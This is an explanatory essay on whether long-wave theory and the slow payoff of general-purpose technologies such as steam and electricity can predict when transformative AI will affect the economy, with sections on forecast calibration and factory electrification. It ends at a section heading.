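# Can the history of technological revolutions tell us when transformative AI will come?

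## What is being forecast, and what a good forecast would need

Economists, historians and forecasters have tried to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy by looking at how long earlier technologies took to do so. They start with a past pattern, such as the decades between the first electric power stations and the rise in factory productivity, or the interval between one technological revolution and the next. They then assume that AI will follow roughly the same schedule and calculate a date.

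The economist Paul Krugman made a forecast of this kind in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He called ChatGPT and its successors "probably an economic story for the 2030s, not for the next few years", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT*. He cited two precedents. Electric motors became widely available in the 1890s, but the big productivity gains came only after World War I. Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971, and the gains came in the 1990s. In his column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI may change everything, but probably not too quickly* (2023), Krugman judged the two lags similar in length. He took the comparison from the economic historian Paul David, who had already offered the history of earlier engines as a guide to the time-frame for information technology (David, 1989).

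Both lags are roughly twenty or thirty years. Counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a lag of that length would end in the 2040s or later, a decade after Krugman's date. So he either counted from an earlier date or expected a shorter lag this time, and he did not explain which.

Other writers forecast from the interval between revolutions instead of the lag within one. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, technology leaps forward every 50 to 60 years. The article places a general crisis at the end of the current, fifth cycle, between 2015 and 2030, with a sixth cycle to follow.

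In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) looks to history for guidance but calls the practice "somewhat odd", since a radical innovation is by definition something new.

### Long waves, general-purpose technologies and transformative AI

A long wave, or Kondratiev wave, is a supposed rise and fall in economic activity lasting about 40 to 60 years. Economists dispute whether such waves exist. The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev wrote about them in the 1920s, and later writers have often attributed them to clusters of new technology. The American think tank ITIF says in *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) that once a set of technologies becomes good, cheap and broadly applicable, the economy usually grows strongly for 20 to 30 years, and then growth slows until the next set matures. The research organisation RAND also describes American productivity growth over the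 past century as cyclical, and considers AI a possible driver of the next cycle.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use widely, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions in many industries. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria, which Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate:

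- Pervasiveness: the technology spreads to most sectors.
- Improvement: it gets better over time, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
- Innovation spawning: it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each criterion for a general-purpose technology to some degree. The accepted cases also differ in how well they meet the criteria. In their comparison, electricity was more pervasive than information technology, but information technology improved more and led to more innovation, and its price fell at least 100 times faster. A forecaster therefore has some freedom in choosing which technologies to compare AI with.

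Transformative AI is the vaguest of the three terms. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, set this beside three other definitions and found all four somewhat ambiguous. One of them, from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, covers anything between a system for a narrow task and superintelligence. To sort out the confusion they proposed three levels:

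- *Narrowly transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. Their precedent is the effect of nuclear weapons on war.
- *Transformative AI* could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society. A general rise in productivity would be a key sign of it, and the precedents are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
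- *Radically transformative AI* could do all this and also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

A change counts as practically irreversible if no group, however motivated and well equipped, could undo it. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would wreck healthcare and trade and probably kill a great many people.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for the middle level, whereas Karnofsky's definition, the more common one, describes their top level. Steam engines, electricity and computers are precedents for the middle level. The top level has only two precedents in history, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that a single technology caused either. A forecaster who uses the spread of electricity to date transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense is therefore applying the lag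 from one kind of event to a much larger kind.

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total-factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total-factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital do not account for. Statisticians can at least measure this, unlike "comparable to the industrial revolution".

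For the middle level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compiled a list of five earlier transformations from the literature on long waves and general-purpose technologies:

| Period | Transformation | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | From water power to large-scale use of coal | Steam power |
| 1825–1850 | Steam power in textiles and railroads | Factories, railroads |
| 1860–1900 | Steel, mechanised manufacturing, lighting, telephones and motors | Electricity, internal combustion engine |
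| 1930–1950 | Synthetic materials and electronics | Mass production |
| 1980– | Computers converge with telecommunications | Computer, internet |

The starting dates are 55, 35, 70 and 50 years apart. The average gap is a little over fifty years, the figure that long-wave writers quote, but the longest gap is twice the shortest.

### Arrival, economic effect and growth change

"When will AI transform the economy?" can refer to three different events. First, somebody builds a machine that can do the job. Second, the machine's effect may later become large enough to measure in economy-wide statistics. Third, the economy's long-run growth rate may change permanently. Historical analogies tend to blur these events, and electricity shows how far apart in time they can be.

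Even the arrival of electricity has several possible dates. Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb in 1879, and his large central power station at Pearl Street in New York was running by 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau wanted an objective rule, so they date the era from the year the technology reached one per cent diffusion in the median sector. That gives 1894, when electricity supplied about one per cent of horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry. The first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up the same year.

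Electricity was slow to raise productivity. David (1990) describes a pronounced slowdown in productivity growth in Britain and the United States between 1890 and 1913, while electric dynamos were spreading. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures, American productivity began to rise only after 1915, once power grids had spread and factories had given machines their own motors. Adoption levelled off around 1929. The lag to 1915 is 36 years from the bulb, 33 from Pearl Street and 21 from the one-per-cent mark. In the table above, the transformation that includes electricity ends in 1900, fifteen years before electricity's effect on productivity appeared.

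Steam had a similar delay. Britain was using steam power in the late eighteenth century, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used steam made up a small fraction of the economy. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites this finding and adds that the gains from AI may come sooner if computing is a better guide than steam.

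Electricity never changed the long-run growth rate of the United States. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he writes that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time, and that apparently none of them altered the long-run rate. The faster productivity growth after 1915 was one of many swings around the same trend. In a set of slides, Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that on the most pessimistic view AI is the latest of them and will keep growth at 2 per cent for a while longer.

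An economic effect can be mistaken for a growth change because any large gain in output looks like faster growth while it is under way. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb to show the difference. Productivity grew faster as households and firms adopted it. Once everyone had it, output per hour stayed permanently higher, but its growth returned to the old rate. One of Jones's illustrative calculations for AI follows the same pattern. If machines replaced all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19 per cent. Spread over twenty years, that adds a little under one percentage point to growth each year. After those twenty years, output would stay higher but growth would return to its earlier rate.

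Many apparent disagreements about when AI will come shrink once it is clear which event each writer means. Krugman's 2030s referred to the economic effect. So does economist Robin Hanson's claim that AI will take decades, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means general-purpose technology). His test is a noticeable effect on figures such as GDP growth or workforce participation. Someone who expects machines to match human researchers by 2028 is talking about an arrival, and could accept Hanson's decades without contradiction. Jones combines the two views. He grants that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but expects only modest effects on economic growth in the medium term. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use yet another threshold, which requires productivity to grow at several times its normal pace.

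Widespread adoption of AI has already come before any clear economic impact. In *Technology and Social Change*, Krugman (2026) wrote in June that AI was everywhere, perhaps after the fastest adoption of any major technology, but that its economic impact remained unclear.

### Calibration, and what makes a forecast scorable

Suppose a forecaster makes twenty predictions and ten come true. Whether that is a good record depends on how confident the forecaster was. If the forecaster was 90 per cent confident in each, about eighteen should have come true, so the forecaster was badly overconfident. Ten is the number to expect if the forecaster was 50 per cent confident in each. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and outcomes. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70 per cent of the events rated at 70 per cent happen.

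A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The overconfident forecaster above scores 0.41 and the other 0.25. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help predict how any particular toss will land.

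All of this arithmetic requires a probability, and past forecasters seldom gave one. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined predictions about events ten or more years ahead and found that most came with no degree of confidence, or with words like "possibly" and "likely", which people interpret very differently.

A scorable forecast also needs a criterion that two people would apply in the same way. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 prediction was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The forecasters did not define the phrase, so nobody can now tell whether it would cover a chess program, or a program that passed IQ tests and could do nothing else. Precise wording may not be enough either, because the data must exist when the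 forecast falls due. Another 1980 prediction was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found figures only for other years.

Finally, a good forecast needs a date, because a prediction that AI will transform the economy "eventually" can never be proved wrong, and one that allows "decades" can't be tested for a very long time.

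Krugman's 2023 forecast meets one of these conditions, since it has a date, the 2030s. But it has no numerical probability, only "probably", and "an economic story" could mean a jump in productivity, a wave of layoffs or heavy investment. His 2026 remark that the impact was still unclear is consistent with that forecast, but it would also be consistent with a forecast of the 2050s. A version that could be scored, with invented numbers, would give a 70 per cent chance that American output per hour grows by more than 2.5 per cent a year on average from 2030 to 2039. Even then, somebody would have to decide how much of the growth was due to AI.

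The INSEAD article's prediction of a crisis between 2015 and 2030 has a different weakness, which is that some kind of general crisis is easy to predict over a fifteen-year window. Muehlhauser points out that forecasters can look accurate by predicting easy things. The remedy is to compare a forecast with what a naive method would have produced, such as extending the existing trend.

Even a carefully worded forecast of transformative AI is hard to judge, because calibration can only be measured across many forecasts and transformative AI will arrive at most once. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70 per cent still fail to happen about three times in ten, so a single outcome proves little about the forecast either way. The most anyone can do is test the forecasting method on earlier cases.

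### Four positions

Writers hold four main positions on how the history of technology applies to AI. The long-wave view is that technological revolutions arrive roughly every fifty years, so we can date AI by its place in the current or next wave. The slow-diffusion view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity, and its economic effect will lag its arrival by decades. A third view is that the great transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, have come at shrinking intervals, so the next should come after a shorter interval and proceed faster than the earlier ones. The fourth is that a tool that reasons can do the inventing and reorganising that slowed earlier technologies, which would make their timetables a poor guide.

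## The case that technological revolutions come about every fifty years

A theory of long waves has to explain why many industries rise and fall together. New technologies appear all the time and mature at different speeds, so one industry should be expanding while another declines, and the economy as a whole should move fairly smoothly. The economist Carlota Perez raises this objection herself in *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change*, and concedes that the life cycles of separate technologies would not add up to long waves. To predict when transformative AI will come, the theory also has to explain why each wave takes about fifty years.

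Long-wave writers have offered four main mechanisms, all of which give some reason for the bunching but no good reason for the fifty-year interval. Schumpeter acknowledged this about his own mechanism.

### Kondratiev: infrastructure that wears out together

Kondratiev was more interested in showing that long waves existed than in explaining them, and worked out a theory only in 1928, after Soviet critics had attacked him on theoretical grounds.

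Kondratiev started from Marx, who had attributed the ordinary business cycle of seven to eleven years to machines wearing out after about ten years. Kondratiev applied the same reasoning to capital goods that last much longer and cost much more. Goldstein's *The Long Wave Debate 1* gives railways, canals and factories as examples, and quotes Kondratiev's claim that the replacement and expansion of such goods "does not take place smoothly but in spurts".

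Changes in the price of capital cause the spurts. In bad decades, people save and few firms invest, so capital eventually becomes cheap enough for very large projects to go ahead. Building them lifts the rest of the economy but also uses up the savings. Capital then becomes more expensive, investment falls after a long delay, and the economy declines until savings have built up again. A feedback loop with a delay tends to overshoot in both directions, as when someone keeps adjusting a shower whose hot water takes a while to arrive.

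On this account, the length of the cycle depends on how long the infrastructure lasts and how slowly investors respond to the price of capital. Neither obviously implies a fifty-year cycle. Rails wear out long before railway cuttings do, and a network built over twenty years will not all need replacing in the same year.

There is some evidence for a fifty-year timescale in infrastructure itself. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, reviews studies that fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of successive transport and energy systems. These systems often took about fifty years to spread, and the gaps between one curve and the next were also about fifty years and surprisingly regular. Other technologies spread much faster and followed one another less regularly. Silverberg accepts that investment in something like railways could be large enough to outweigh everything else in the economy, but he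 writes that it is "still a mystery" why these replacement cycles should last fifty years.

In the 1970s, the American engineer Jay Forrester came closer to explaining a regular cycle with a computer model. In his model, firms that make capital goods also need capital goods themselves. When demand rises, they order equipment from one another and can't tell these orders apart from lasting demand, so they build too much and then stop, which produces a regular cycle. Silverberg objects that the cycle is too regular, because economists would have found anything so distinct in the real economy whatever method they used.

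Leon Trotsky, the Bolshevik leader, had a more basic objection. He agreed that capitalism went through long periods of fast and slow growth, but he denied that it had an internal rhythm of fifty years. He thought the length of each period depended on outside events such as the conquest of new territories, the discovery of resources, wars and revolutions. Kondratiev replied that these events were not really outside the system. He argued that capitalism draws in new markets when economic conditions call for them, and that wars tend to break out during upswings, when countries compete hardest for markets and raw materials. Several Western economists later sided with Trotsky, apparently without knowing it, by attributing the waves to major wars, which would make the timing of the next wave depend on politics.

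Kondratiev's theory had one notable success. It correctly implied that the Great Depression was not the final crisis of capitalism and that growth would return, although predicting a recovery is much easier than predicting its date.

### Schumpeter: entrepreneurs and their imitators

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter named the wave after Kondratiev but attributed it to a different cause. In his theory, growth starts with entrepreneurs who introduce an innovation, by which he meant any change in how an economy supplies goods, such as a new machine, a new market or the department store. Kuznets (1940), in *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, calls the entrepreneur, the innovation and the banking system a "triple alliance" because it takes all three to start economic change.

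When an innovation succeeds, other firms copy it, improve it and compete away the first firm's unusual profits. If the innovation is big enough, it creates a leading sector that drives growth across the whole economy until returns diminish and another sector takes over. Schumpeter identified an industrial-revolution wave from the 1780s to 1842, a wave of steam and steel from 1842 to 1897, and a wave of electricity, chemistry and motors from 1898.

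The first two cycles lasted roughly 55 years each, and later writers have often credited Schumpeter with a theory of fifty-year cycles. He denied having one. Silverberg quotes him as saying that "there is nothing in the working of our model to point to periodicity", if periodicity means a constant period. Schumpeter held that the length of each cycle depends on the particular innovation, the structure of the industries that respond to it, and the financial conditions and habits of the time, all of which differ from one cycle to the next. He thought it unjustified to deny that a phenomenon exists merely because it doesn't meet "certain arbitrary standards of regularity".

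In practice Schumpeter used a much tidier scheme, with short cycles of 40 months, middle cycles of 10 years and long cycles of 60 years. Each middle cycle contained three short ones, and each long cycle contained six middle ones. According to Goldstein, this nesting gives the long wave what regularity it has, because a turn in a shorter cycle sets off the turn in the longer one. But that doesn't explain why there should be six middle cycles in each long one. Schumpeter insisted that the scheme did not follow from his model, and then applied it through the rest of the book. Silverberg complains that this leaves it unclear what evidence could have counted against him.

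Kuznets doubted that there would be waves at all. He argued that entrepreneurs would not stop innovating while others copied their last success. They would move on to another industry, so innovations would arrive in a steady stream, and the economy might advance in jerks but not in cycles.

A later simulation partly answers him. Silverberg and his colleague Doris Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrive at random, at a constant average rate, with no clustering. Each innovation comes in the form of new machinery, and firms invest more in the machinery that earns more. The model still produced strong fluctuations in the range of 40 to 60 years, though they were not strictly periodic. So long waves could be real without recurring at fixed intervals, and someone who knew when the last wave began would still be unable to predict when the next one will begin.

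### Mensch: depressions that force firms to innovate

In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch proposed a reason why basic innovations cluster. A basic innovation opens a new industry by putting an invention to commercial use for the first time, which can happen decades after the invention is made. Mensch found that inventions were scattered more randomly through time than basic innovations, which suggests that people have ideas at any time but firms act on them in bunches.

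He attributed the bunching to investors' behaviour. As Ayres (1989) summarises it in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves*, investors avoid risky long-term ventures during prosperity and become more willing to back them during stagnation. There is little reason to gamble on something new while the old industries are still very profitable, but once their profits fall, firms have few alternatives. The resulting basic innovations grow into new industries, which bring prosperity until they too run out of room to grow.

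The length of this cycle depends on how long a generation of industries takes to become unprofitable and how long new ones take to grow large enough to matter. Perez says that a technology can take months, years or decades to mature after its introduction, depending on the product. Mensch's mechanism would work just as well with a cycle of thirty or eighty years.

The direction of causation is also in question. The economist Jacob Schmookler had argued from patent records that innovation follows growing demand, so good times should produce more of it. Silverberg suggests that Schmookler and Mensch could both be right, because patents mostly record small improvements while Mensch was writing about radical departures. But Silverberg and Lehnert found that innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, and that the influence ran only from innovation to the economy. This is harder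 to reconcile with Mensch, whose theory also requires the economy to influence innovation.

The British economist Christopher Freeman and his co-workers changed the theory in a way that Ayres considers more convincing. They argued that a boom can come from the spread of much older technologies that needed a long time to mature, not only from innovations made in the slump just before it. This fits well with Ayres's account of the boom after the Second World War, which he attributes largely to steel, cars, petroleum and electrical goods, all of which were well established before the war. The change makes the history easier to explain, but if a boom can come decades after a technology's first commercial use, the date of that first use is little help in predicting when the boom will come.

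### Freeman and Perez: new technology, old institutions

Perez has the best explanation of why industries would rise and fall together, which is that technologies grow in systems. Once homes have electricity, a firm can sell as many electrical appliances as it can invent, and once grocers and homes have freezers, frozen food becomes easy to sell. Suppliers, training, regulations and habits all build up around the system, making products that fit it much cheaper to introduce than products that don't. For example, manufacturers first used transistors to make radios portable, and the early integrated chips of the 1960s went mainly into hearing aids and a couple of minor military uses.

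The same process uses up the opportunities. It took decades for every home to get a cooker, a refrigerator and a washing machine, but electric can openers and carving knives reached most of their possible buyers in a few years. The later products are smaller ideas, and everything they need is already in place. Because these systems depend on one another, many of them mature at about the same time, and investors then look for something else.

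A new set of technologies can break through at this point if it relies on an input that is very cheap and looks likely to stay cheap. Perez names coal for the railways, steel for the age of electricity and heavy engineering, petroleum for cars and plastics, and chips for information technology. A cheap input changes the calculations of millions of firms without anyone coordinating them. It also brings new ways of organising work, which raise productivity in old industries as well as new ones.

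Firms can change faster than governments, schools, unions and laws, which were built for the previous set of technologies. Because of this mismatch, growth is irregular, some people and regions get rich while others lose their livelihoods, and old policies stop working or make things worse. Pressure builds until the institutions change too, and then the technology can spread fully and prosperity follows.

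Perez puts each half of this at two or three decades, and the interval between revolutions at 50 or 60 years. She bases these figures on the historical record, writing that the mismatch "historically has lasted two or three decades", and does not derive that length from anything else. If it depended on the length of a career, because managers who learned the old methods hold things up until they retire, the interval would shrink whenever firms replaced their managers sooner or retrained them faster. Perez also says that political consensus or conflict strongly affects the speed of the transition, and she hopes that understanding it better will help societies get through it more quickly. If good policy can shorten the mismatch, the interval between revolutions can't be constant.

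She studies the long wave mainly for guidance on which institutions to build, rather than to date the next revolution. She thinks forecasters can predict a technology's direction fairly reliably once it exists, for instance that microprocessors will get smaller and faster.

Freeman took a similar position in *As Time Goes By*, a history of the modern economy that he wrote with Francisco Louçã. Louçã restates the argument in OpenMind's *Culture, Values and the Long Waves of Capitalist Development*. He regrets that so many researchers followed Kondratiev in looking for waves in total output and prices. During a structural crisis some industries boom while others shrink, so total output can rise or fall. Britain in the 1830s and 1840s and the United States in the 1880s seem to have kept growing during theirs. Louçã would therefore not count the lack of a slump in the output figures as evidence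 against the theory.

To justify the word "waves" and not just "stages", he says, one has to find things that recur. He and Freeman name five: exceptional profits for innovators, clusters of related innovations, new ways of running firms, crises of adjustment, and changes in how governments regulate the economy. None of these has to recur on schedule. Silverberg describes the phases in their history as "by no means strictly regular or periodic". This is probably the most defensible version of the long-wave view, and it is of almost no use for calculating a date. (How well any regular interval fits the data is a separate statistical question.)

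### Perez's five great surges

People who calculate dates usually start from a list in Perez's 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She calls a revolution's spread through the economy a great surge, and dates the start of each surge to a single event that showed what the new technology could do.

| Start | Event | Main technologies | Years to next start |
|---|---|---|---|
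| 1771 | Richard Arkwright opens his cotton mill at Cromford, England | Mechanised cotton, water power, canals | 58 |
| 1829 | The *Rocket* locomotive wins the Rainhill trials | Steam power and railways | 46 |
| 1875 | Andrew Carnegie's steelworks opens near Pittsburgh | Steel, electricity, heavy engineering | 33 |
| 1908 | Henry Ford launches the Model T | Cars, oil, mass production | 63 |
| 1971 | Intel introduces the microprocessor | Computers and telecommunications | – |

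The gaps average exactly fifty years, but this is weaker evidence of a regular cycle than it seems, because the average depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of surges. Four gaps between 1771 and 1971 will always average fifty years, wherever the three middle dates fall. Ayres starts his fourth transformation in the 1930s, more than twenty years after Perez's fourth surge, but he gets the same average because his dates run from about 1775 to the mid-1970s.

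Perez divides each surge into two halves. During *installation*, investors pour money into the new industries and their infrastructure, usually too much of it, and a financial crash follows. The crash starts a *turning point*, when governments and firms change the rules. During *deployment*, the technology spreads through the whole economy and many more people share in the gains.

The surge that began with the Model T shows how this works. Ford's assembly line and cheap petroleum made the car affordable, and the car and oil industries grew extremely fast through the 1920s. Share prices rose with them until the crash of 1929, which ended 21 years of installation. Carmaking was still advancing but, as OpenMind's chapter points out, it could not pull the American economy out of the depression of the 1930s, which political crises, international conflicts and monetary trouble made worse.

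The turning point lasted more than a decade and included a world war. Perez lists the institutions that came out of it. Governments began to manage demand through taxes and public spending, recognised unions, set up social security and shortened the working week. The international institutions were the Bretton Woods monetary system, the Marshall Plan and the International Monetary Fund. Nearly all of these helped to create or protect mass markets for mass-produced goods.

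Deployment came in the 1950s and 1960s, with suburbs, motorways and houses full of appliances. Perez remarks that most people in the 1920s or 1930s would not have believed a forecast of this. By the early 1970s, when the microprocessor had just come out, the car industry was mature. Sales grew slowly if at all, unsold stock piled up, and experts thought the future lay in a single standardised "world car".

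The sequence helps explain a lot of history. But the Model T surge took 63 years, nearly twice as long as the one before it, and its length presumably depended on the depression and the world war as well as on the technology.

### From the theory to a date for AI

Turning the list into a forecast takes three steps, and each one needs an assumption that the mechanisms do not supply.

1. *Choose the last starting date.* The usual choice is 1971. This assumes that the microprocessor began the latest surge and that AI will begin the next one. The exact year matters less. Starting from 1975, as Ayres does, moves everything by only four years.
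2. *Add a period.* With Perez's 50 or 60 years, the next surge starts between 2021 and 2031, which fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 rather well. This assumes that the next gap will be close to the average. The gaps in her list run from 33 to 63 years, and would put the start anywhere from 2004 to 2034.
3. *Add the phases.* Two or three decades of installation and turning point would bring deployment, and with it the broad economic gains, to somewhere between 2041 and 2061. Deployment itself would then last another two or three decades. This assumes that institutions will take as long to adapt to AI as they took to adapt to cars and electricity, and that AI is a revolution of the same size as those.

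The date that comes out is for AI's economic effect, not for its arrival or for a change in long-run growth.

The assumption in the first step would cause the largest error if it were wrong. Perez treats AI as part of the information-technology surge that is under way, and her criteria suggest the same, because a new revolution should have its own cheap input and AI still runs on chips. If so, there is no new period to add. Deployment of the 1971 surge should have begun between 1991 and 2001 and should end by 2031 at the latest. So the same theory, counted from the same year, can put the boom that includes AI either decades in the future or close to its end.

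The second reading already fits the dates poorly. Louçã, writing after the recession of 2007 to 2009, still described a mismatch between computers and institutions. By then at least 38 years had passed since the microprocessor, and Perez's two or three decades should have been over. A defender can answer that this turning point has taken longer than the earlier ones, but the mechanism sets no limit on the delay, so a defender could still give the same answer in 2061.

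Other long-wave writers start from different lists and so get different dates. For example, *Kondratieff Waves, Technological Modes, and the Theory of Production Revolutions* (Grinin 2019) projects a final phase of "self-regulating systems" that begins in the 2030s or 2040s.

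## The case that general-purpose technologies take decades to pay off

Economists who expect AI to pay off slowly ask how long an existing technology will take to raise productivity across the whole economy. They make no claim about when the next technological revolution will begin, which is what long-wave writers try to predict. A gap of twenty or ninety years between revolutions would be evidence against the long-wave writers' fifty-year cycle, but it wouldn't affect the economists' argument.

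Most of the evidence offered for this case comes from the electrification of American factories. Paul David made the example famous in 1990, when economists were puzzling over a remark by the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric dynamos. In 1899, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

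### How factories switched to electricity

David drew on the engineering history in Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). A typical factory of the 1880s had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Belts ran down from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and friction in them wasted between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a main shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

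Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Most early users put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Printers and clothing makers liked the clean, steady power, but steam was still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to use *group drive*, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors. One department could work late without turning the shafts in the others, and architects could add wings in any direction. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so this saving lowered the total cost by less than 1 per cent.

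The last step was *unit drive*, which put a motor on every machine. During the 1890s, most engineers advised against it except for the largest machines. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.

Unit drive got rid of the shafts, so manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, let in daylight and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric driving. Many had raised output by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These early enthusiasts may have done better than most, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

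Unit drive became the most common arrangement only after World War I. Devine puts electric motors at 25 per cent of factory drive in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Their share grew slightly more in the first decade than in the second, but on the figures he reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing rose by about 12 per cent in the first and about 72 per cent in the second. A forecaster who had only counted motors would have expected the boom ten years too early, because the gain depended on how factories used them.

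### Why it took forty years

Electrification was slow mainly because the old steam-driven factories still worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam-driven factory makes a product for 90 cents in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric factory could make it for 75 cents, plus 20 cents to pay for the building and machines. An owner who has already paid for a steam-driven factory keeps it, because making the product there costs 90 cents and switching would raise that to 95. A firm that has to build a factory anyway would pay the 20 cents either way, so it chooses electricity at 95 cents over steam at 110. Most of the switch therefore has to wait until old factories wear out or growing demand requires new ones.

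Suppliers also had to change. Toolmakers had always built machines to run off a belt, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909, factories themselves generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919, they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities, which had built bigger and cheaper power stations.

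David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the rapid growth of US manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the combination of cheap power and expensive labour. Labour had become expensive for reasons that had little to do with electricity. More than a million European immigrants a year had come to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted this and new laws then ended it. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and employers responded by choosing workers more carefully, keeping them longer and reorganising their jobs. Total-factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

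This makes it harder to treat the lag as a property of the technology, because the boom might have come ten years later if the war and the immigration laws had.

Britain was slow to build large power stations, and put up most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. But by the end of the 1930s, its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright think a country that follows can move faster because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes. Still, productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 per cent a year before the war to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, a much smaller increase than in America.

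### Steam, computers and measured adoption lags

Steam took even longer than electricity to pay off, apparently for different reasons. Crafts blamed the delay until 1830 on the small size of the industries that used steam, and Kishtainy adds the need to reorganise work by moving workers into factories. But in America, switching from water power to steam required much less rebuilding than switching to electricity did. Devine notes that manufacturers mostly chose steam because it was cheaper, or because it worked in places and seasons where water power didn't.

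Much of steam's delay came from the engine itself. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, starts his account with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712. The engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not factory wheels, and it burned so much coal that it was practical mainly at coal mines. It was also far too heavy for a vehicle. James Watt and others solved these problems one by one, and steamships and locomotives came only about a century after Newcomen's engine.

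Computers may have been slow to raise productivity simply because they made up only a small share of output and of the capital stock. Triplett (1998) lists this among the common explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. Even a technology that improves quickly can't do much for the whole economy if it accounts for 1 per cent of equipment. By one estimate that David and Wright cite, computers and other office machinery provided at most 1.5 per cent of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent in 1990.

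David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, accepts that this explanation may be true but finds it incomplete, because it could explain why computers did not speed up growth but not why growth slowed. American total-factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent from 1966 to 1989.

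These explanations would lead to different forecasts for AI. If AI is held up the way steam was, the wait will end when engineers make the systems good enough. If firms have to rebuild themselves around it, as they did with electricity, better systems won't be enough. And if the problem is only that AI is still a small part of the economy, the wait depends on how fast spending on it grows. A forecaster who applies the average lag from past technologies to AI assumes about the same mix of causes.

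Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) measured adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely across technologies and countries, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average measures how long countries took to adopt a technology, not how long it took to raise their productivity, so it doesn't support David's argument. The average also includes poor countries that got the technology long after the leaders. People in much of the world could use ChatGPT within weeks of its release, so by this measure the lag for AI was close to zero, but we can infer very little from that about when AI will pay off.

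### The productivity J-curve

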